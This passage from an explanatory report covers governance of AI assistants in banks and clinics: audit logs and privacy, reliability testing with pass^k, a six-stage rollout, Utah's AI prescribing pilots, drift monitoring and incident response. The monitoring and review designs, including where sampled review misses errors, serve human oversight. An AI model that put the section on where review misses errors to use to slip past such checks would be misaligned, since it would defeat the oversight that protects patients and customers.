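The EU's logging duties start on the same delayed dates as its other duties for high-risk systems. Zhao points out that Article 12 requires logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim such as "a person approves every external email." Six months is also a short time to keep logs in medicine, where a patient may complain long after an injury.

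None of these rules explicitly requires an organisation to record its assistant's inferred intent, its assistant's confidence or the confirmation screen. An organisation could comply with all of them and still be unable to explain why its assistant acted.

### Full records and personal data

A log that passes the stranger test could easily become a second copy of the patient's record, which different staff could read and hackers could steal separately. The GDPR and HIPAA's minimum necessary standard both weigh against such duplication. But leaving out everything sensitive would defeat the log's purpose, because an auditor can't use a field that the clinic never recorded.

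Much of the conflict disappears if the log points to information instead of copying it. For the warfarin refill, it can store the note's reference number, version and hash. An authorised investigator can then open the note in the patient's record and use the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. This works only if the record system keeps old versions, so the clinic should test that it does before relying on this method.

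Some details, such as the image of the confirmation screen, are stored nowhere else. These belong in encrypted storage with tighter access and their own deletion date. Kodathala's system can erase the encrypted contents of an entry and leave the rest in place, so the hash chain still passes its check. This works only if the chain covers a hash of the encrypted contents rather than the contents themselves. A plain hash of a short value, such as a warfarin dose, is risky because anyone could hash every likely dose and find the match.

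A patient's request for deletion does not necessarily override the duty to keep records. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, so a clinic can usually keep the entry for a signed prescription. It has less reason to keep an assistant's mistaken guess that a patient was pregnant if the nurse dismissed it and nothing followed. An organization could delete declined suggestions like this once the process owner has reviewed the routine, but it should keep dismissed safety warnings for as long as the related payment or prescription record.

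The log also holds information about staff, such as the 41 seconds nurse N-14 spent on the confirmation. Incident investigators should be able to see that figure because it helps show whether the nurse actually checked, but managers should not use it to judge individual nurses. Staff should know this before logging starts, since a nurse who expects to be ranked may rush the check.

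## How to test the assistant and widen its freedom in stages

An audit trail helps explain an error after it happens. Before giving an assistant any freedom, a bank or clinic also needs to know how often the assistant will make errors, which a demonstration or a vendor's accuracy figure rarely shows.

### Why average success is the wrong measure

Testers should count serious errors separately from the overall success rate. A serious error here means a proposal or action that involves the wrong person, account, amount or dose, or that ignores a refusal or a fixed prohibition. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 invoices, ten of which carry a changed account number. It handles the other 990 correctly but pays all ten changed accounts without asking anyone to phone the supplier. Its success rate is 99 percent, even though it would pay every fraudster who sent an invoice with a changed account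 number.

A single score also doesn't show whether the assistant would get the same case right again. Language models can give different answers to identical input, so testers need to run each case several times. If *c* of *n* runs are correct, the chance that *k* runs drawn from them are all correct is

pass^*k* = [*c*(*c* − 1)…(*c* − *k* + 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *k* + 1)]

For example, if an assistant drafts the same refill six times and gets it right five times, its single-try score is 83 percent. The chance that four runs picked at random from those six are all correct is (5 × 4 × 3 × 2)/(6 × 5 × 4 × 3), or 33 percent. Vendors may instead quote pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, which here is 100 percent for four tries. That measure suits a programmer who can try several versions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit payments, which a bank sends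 only once.

Long tasks have a similar problem. If a task has twenty steps and each is 99 percent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. For the whole task to be 99 percent reliable, each step would have to be about 99.95 percent reliable. (This assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one.)

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test, published in November, has 136 groups of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries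 and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human answers were correct about 91 percent of the time. The test also gave the models no tools or long tasks, so it can't predict how often an assistant will mishandle an invoice.

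Two of its findings still matter for office assistants. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Running a case again can therefore expose an unstable answer but not a consistent mistake. Visual errors also made up 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Where possible, an assistant should read an account number or dose directly from the payment system or patient record instead of a screenshot.

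### Tests on health records and financial tasks

The 70 percent result that Chu and colleagues cite matches MedAgentBench, a test that Stanford University researchers published in 2025. Physicians wrote 300 tasks for a simulated record system with 100 patients. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 85 percent of the tasks that required just looking up information, but only 54 percent of those that required changing a record. OpenAI's 99 percent safety result for GPT-6 Astra is much newer, but an action can be safe without completing the task.

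Evidence on financial tasks is weaker. The 2025 Finance Agent Benchmark contains 537 expert-written questions that require research in company filings. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8 percent correctly, but none of the tasks involved moving money. *τ-Knowledge*, published in March 2026, tested agents on work closer to a bank's, in which they handled simulated customer requests, searched about 700 policy documents and updated accounts. The best agent completed roughly a quarter of the tasks on a single try, and results got worse when agents had to succeed on repeated tries.

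Both financial tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models a bank could buy today would perform. The design of *τ-Knowledge* is still worth copying because the test checks the final state of the accounts and repeats each task.

Trials of AI agents in live care are scarce. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies up to December 2025 and found 43 whose systems met its definition of an agent. Most of these studies took place in simulations or laboratories, and few reported patient outcomes or whether the agent caused harm.

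*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) graded the evidence for 29 agents on a scale from E0 to E3. Twenty were at E0, meaning no peer-reviewed evaluation, and nine were at E1, which covers simulations and early observation. None had reached E2, a prospective comparison in clinical work, or E3, a randomised or similar trial with outcomes that matter to patients. All three products for prior authorisation were at E0, although vendors already sell agents for this work.

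Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that high accuracy on past data does not show that a tool is useful for diagnosis. They call for prospective tests, studies of how staff use the tool, and monitoring after deployment. A clinic that buys an assistant now will have to produce much of this evidence itself.

### Six stages

The sequence below lets a bank or clinic collect that evidence while limiting the harm from mistakes. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole. The sample sizes come mostly from the rule of three. The limits for unwanted proposals and reviewers' catch rates are based on judgement, and each organisation should set its own.

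| Stage | Pass mark and sample | What sends the assistant back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past cases | No serious error in 300 different cases that the assistant did not learn from | Any serious error. Repair the routine and start again with new cases |
| 2. Rare and altered cases | All runs correct for 75 groups of four cases, with four runs of each case (1,200 runs) | Any serious error. Return to stage 1 |
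| 3. Shadow mode | No serious error in 300 proposals, and fewer than 5 percent unwanted, over at least one month-end | A serious error returns it to stage 2. Too many unwanted proposals extend the trial |
| 4. Confirmation of every action | No serious error in 300 to 500 proposals, depending on how many errors reviewers catch | A serious error, or reviewers who catch fewer than 60 percent of planted errors. Return to stage 3 |
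| 5. Review of every action afterwards | No serious error in 3,000 actions | Any serious error. Return to stage 4 |
| 6. Review of a sample | No final pass. Sampling continues for as long as the assistant runs | A serious error returns it to stage 4. An unexplained change in the figures returns it to stage 5 |

Each routine has to pass separately. A hundred clean refills for blood pressure drugs are no reason to trust the assistant with warfarin.

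Only actions in consequence tiers 1 and 2, such as placing a low-risk refill draft in the doctor's queue, can go beyond stage 4. Tier 3 actions still need confirmation each time, because a good test record does not make a payment easier to recover. Tier 4 actions stay prohibited.

A strict pass mark will also hold back some good assistants. If an assistant makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, it has a 26 percent chance of making at least one in a 300-case trial. The organisation could allow one error, but would then need about 474 cases to support the same 1 percent limit. The organisation should choose between these rules before the trial starts, because extending a disappointing trial until it looks acceptable can let a bad assistant pass.

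### Replay and altered cases

In a replay, the assistant works through past cases in a copy of the payment system or patient record. It must see only what was available at the time of each case. Otherwise it could find the answer in the record, for example in a prescription signed later. The cases should include many in which the right response was to do nothing.

Staff decisions are only a starting point for grading the assistant's answers, because staff may have used a workaround or missed an error. When the assistant and a staff member disagree, a reviewer who doesn't know who gave which answer should judge both.

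By the rule of three, the 3,000 clean actions in stage 5 support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 clean runs would support one below 1 in 10,000. Software can reach 30,000 runs quickly by repeating cases, but this adds no new cases. For example, a department with 200 invoices a month has 2,400 from the past year, and replaying each one 13 times gives 31,200 runs. If all the runs are clean, the bank has good evidence that the assistant handles those invoices consistently. For other invoices of the same kind, the bank has only 2,400 examples, which support an error rate below about 1 in 800.

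Even a year's invoices may include no fraud, so the second stage uses rare and deliberately altered cases. Testers take one case and make three more versions, changing one fact each time. Some changes, such as a new account number or a doctor's note that lowers the dose, should alter the decision, while others, such as a new supplier logo, should make no difference. An assistant that stops every fraud but also asks about every changed logo hasn't learned which changes matter.

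Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the 12 best models failed any of the four questions in a group, it usually failed only one. A bank that tested only one version of each invoice could easily miss the version its assistant gets wrong.

Testers choose difficult cases for this stage, so its results do not estimate the everyday error rate. After a failure, they need new cases for the next attempt, because the vendor might fix only the known examples and leave the underlying fault.

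### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the assistant observes live work and records what it would have done, without acting on it. This exposes problems that a replay may miss, such as slow screens, interruptions and recently changed forms. It also shows how often the assistant would have started a task nobody wanted.

Staff should not see the assistant's proposals during the trial. A nurse who sees a suggested dose may copy it, and the assistant would then appear to have predicted the nurse's choice. At the end of each day, a reviewer can compare the assistant's log with what staff did and note when the assistant should have offered help but didn't.

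The time this takes depends mainly on volume. A clinic where the assistant would make 60 proposals a day would have 300 in a week, whereas a bank with 200 supplier invoices a month would need six weeks to reach that number. Both test periods should include a month-end, when work is busier and exceptions may be more common.

Shadow mode can't show what people will do with the proposals. It also becomes less informative after the first wrong step in a long task, because the assistant never sees the consequences of its mistake. For example, if the assistant would have opened the wrong patient's record, the trial won't show whether it would have noticed the wrong name and gone back.

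### From confirmation to sampling

At the fourth stage, for example, the nurse checks each low-risk refill draft before it enters the doctor's queue, and the doctor still signs it.

A run of approvals is weaker evidence of the assistant's reliability if the reviewer misses errors. Let *c* be the share of errors the reviewer catches, measured with planted errors, and *p* the assistant's real error rate. The chance that the reviewer finds no errors in *n* proposals is (1 − *cp*)ⁿ, so if none are found, the upper limit on *p* is about 3/(*cn*). For a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors, finding none in 300 proposals supports a limit of 1.7 percent, and a limit of 1 percent requires 500 proposals.

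At the fifth stage, drafts go straight to the doctor's queue, and the nurse must check every one later the same day, while errors are still easy to correct. If the doctor signs a refill on Monday and the patient starts taking the tablets on Tuesday, a review on Friday is of little use.

Sampling saves more time but finds faults more slowly. Suppose the assistant prepares 300 drafts a week, 1 percent are wrong, and the nurse checks 30 of them at random. Each week's sample has a 26 percent chance of including a wrong draft. Even if the nurse recognised every error, it would take about four weeks on average to find one, and by then the assistant would have produced about a dozen wrong drafts. The clinic should therefore keep checking all unusual drafts, such as those for a new drug or after a recent change of dose, and sample only the ordinary ones.

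### Utah's acne pilot

Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, is a public example of staged oversight, though it involves a prescribing system rather than an assistant that watches users.

Bruce reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. ASCO AI in Oncology says these reviews happen daily. After the 500th patient, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

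These stages resemble the last three in the table, except that Utah lets the system issue prescriptions, which the consequence tiers would prohibit for an office assistant. The state accepts that risk for a short list of topical acne treatments.

If the assistant makes no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent on its error rate. A system with a 1 percent error rate would still have a 37 percent chance of getting through this stage without an error.

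| True error rate | Chance of 100 clean cases | Chance of 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Less than 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

Five hundred clean cases lower the limit to 0.6 percent. That is good evidence against an error rate of 1 percent, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. This may be enough for a mild rash, but not for a drug that could kill someone. We also could not infer anything about other drugs from 500 clean acne prescriptions.

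A perfect record is unlikely. Nolla Health, the company behind the pilot, says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96 percent, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100. Some disagreements may be matters of preference, so reviewers need to record whether each one was an error and how much harm it could have done.

A physician's agreement with the system also does not guarantee a good result for the patient. The physician may approve a cream that later causes a severe reaction, or be influenced by seeing the system's choice first. One member of the physician team overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. That is a good reason to have someone independent repeat a sample of the reviews, though it does not make them wrong. Utah announced on the day the pilot began that it was working with third-party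 evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

In Doctronic's refill programme, another Utah pilot, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is worth copying because it prevents hundreds of easy renewals from hiding problems with a difficult drug.

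The Utah Department of Commerce has published pass marks for another company, Legion. Physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of its first 250 renewal decisions, which they review beforehand, and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion could therefore pass with four disagreements in the first stage, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6 percent, and nine in the second, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6 percent. These marks are reasonable if most disagreements are minor, but too lenient if even one involves a dangerous dose.

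In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot despite its staged design, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

### Monitoring for drift

An assistant that passed every test can become less reliable when its surroundings change, which is called drift. Xu and colleagues give the example of a sepsis warning model used in 24 hospitals. Its alerts increased by 43 percent within three weeks of the hospitals' first COVID-19 case. Because of the new disease, the hospitals were treating different patients from those the model had learned from.

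A bank or clinic can detect some drift by tracking how many proposals staff correct, refuse or leave unanswered each week. Suppose nurses normally correct 2 percent of 300 weekly drafts, or six. That number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2.4. A common rule is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 14 or more corrections.

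A fall in corrections may also be a bad sign, because nurses may have stopped reading the drafts. The process owner should compare the correction rate with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If both fall, reviewers are probably checking less carefully.

Weekly totals are too crude to reveal a rise in rare errors, so the assistant should also rerun a fixed set of difficult cases in the test system every week, including a changed account and a lowered warfarin dose. Complaints from suppliers and calls from pharmacists can reveal mistakes that every internal check missed. Staff need a simple way to link these reports to the assistant's log.

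### Retesting after a change

The organisation should retest the assistant after any change to its model, settings, instructions or permissions, and after a new form, policy or group of patients. Changing a single setting can greatly affect performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the strict measure fell from 92.4 to 74.3 percent when Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort from the highest setting to low. A bank might make the same change to save money, without thinking of the result as a new model.

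A vendor may also replace a model without the customer doing anything. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash during the project by Kelly and colleagues, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A contract should require notice of these changes and let the customer keep the old version until it has tested the new one. A more expensive model isn't always more reliable. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5 percent on the strict measure, while the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8 percent.

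Retesting can take less time than the first round. Software can run the old and new versions on the same 2,400 invoices and show a reviewer only the cases where their outputs differ. The new version should then pass the altered cases and a short period in shadow mode before it takes over. The old version can keep working in the meantime, unless a new policy has made its routine wrong.

Someone must be able to refuse a change. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to approve in writing any amendment to Nolla's proposal, which includes its safety protocol. A clinic could similarly require signatures from the vendor, the process owner and the person responsible for patient safety.

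### When something goes wrong

If a clinic discovers that its assistant has been drafting warfarin refills at old doses, and that a nurse and a doctor both missed one of the errors, the clinic should attend to the patient before fixing the software.

1. A clinician contacts the patient, checks for bleeding, arranges a blood test if needed and corrects the prescription.
2. The named owner of the stop switch disables the assistant's login. Someone saves the log before anyone changes the routine.
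3. Staff use the log to find every refill prepared with the same version of the routine, then check each one against the doctor's notes. The first patient to complain may not be the only one affected.
4. The clinic tells affected patients what happened and what it is doing about it.
5. The process owner finds the cause, repairs the routine and adds the case to the permanent test set.
6. The repaired routine goes back through replay, altered cases and shadow mode. Other routines can resume sooner if the investigation shows that they don't share the fault.

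For a wrong payment, the first step is to contact the bank that received it.

Some incidents also have legal deadlines. US banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their operations. Such an incident can be a failure with no attacker involved. If a consumer reports a wrong transfer, Regulation E generally gives the bank ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally returns the money. A hospital must report within ten working days any death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, but a clinic's AI assistant may not legally be a device. The organisation should therefore have its own reporting rule that doesn't depend on how the law classifies the software.

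That rule should include near misses. A nurse who corrects a wrong dose has found a fault that could harm the next patient, and staff are more likely to report it if they don't expect blame. Legion's monthly reports to Utah must include approved and refused renewals, agreement with physicians, complaints and any harm to health.

Grading incidents by severity helps a reviewer see whether they are getting worse. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, says the incidents reported in the Doctronic pilot ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published medical scale. That is somewhat reassuring, but physicians check only about a tenth of renewals after the first 250 in a drug class, so some errors may go unreported.

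The contract should specify who pays for repairs. Utah doesn't let Nolla use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. A bank or clinic should ask its vendor to promise not to disclaim such liability either, because a vendor that can disclaim all liability has less reason to report a fault it finds before its customer does.
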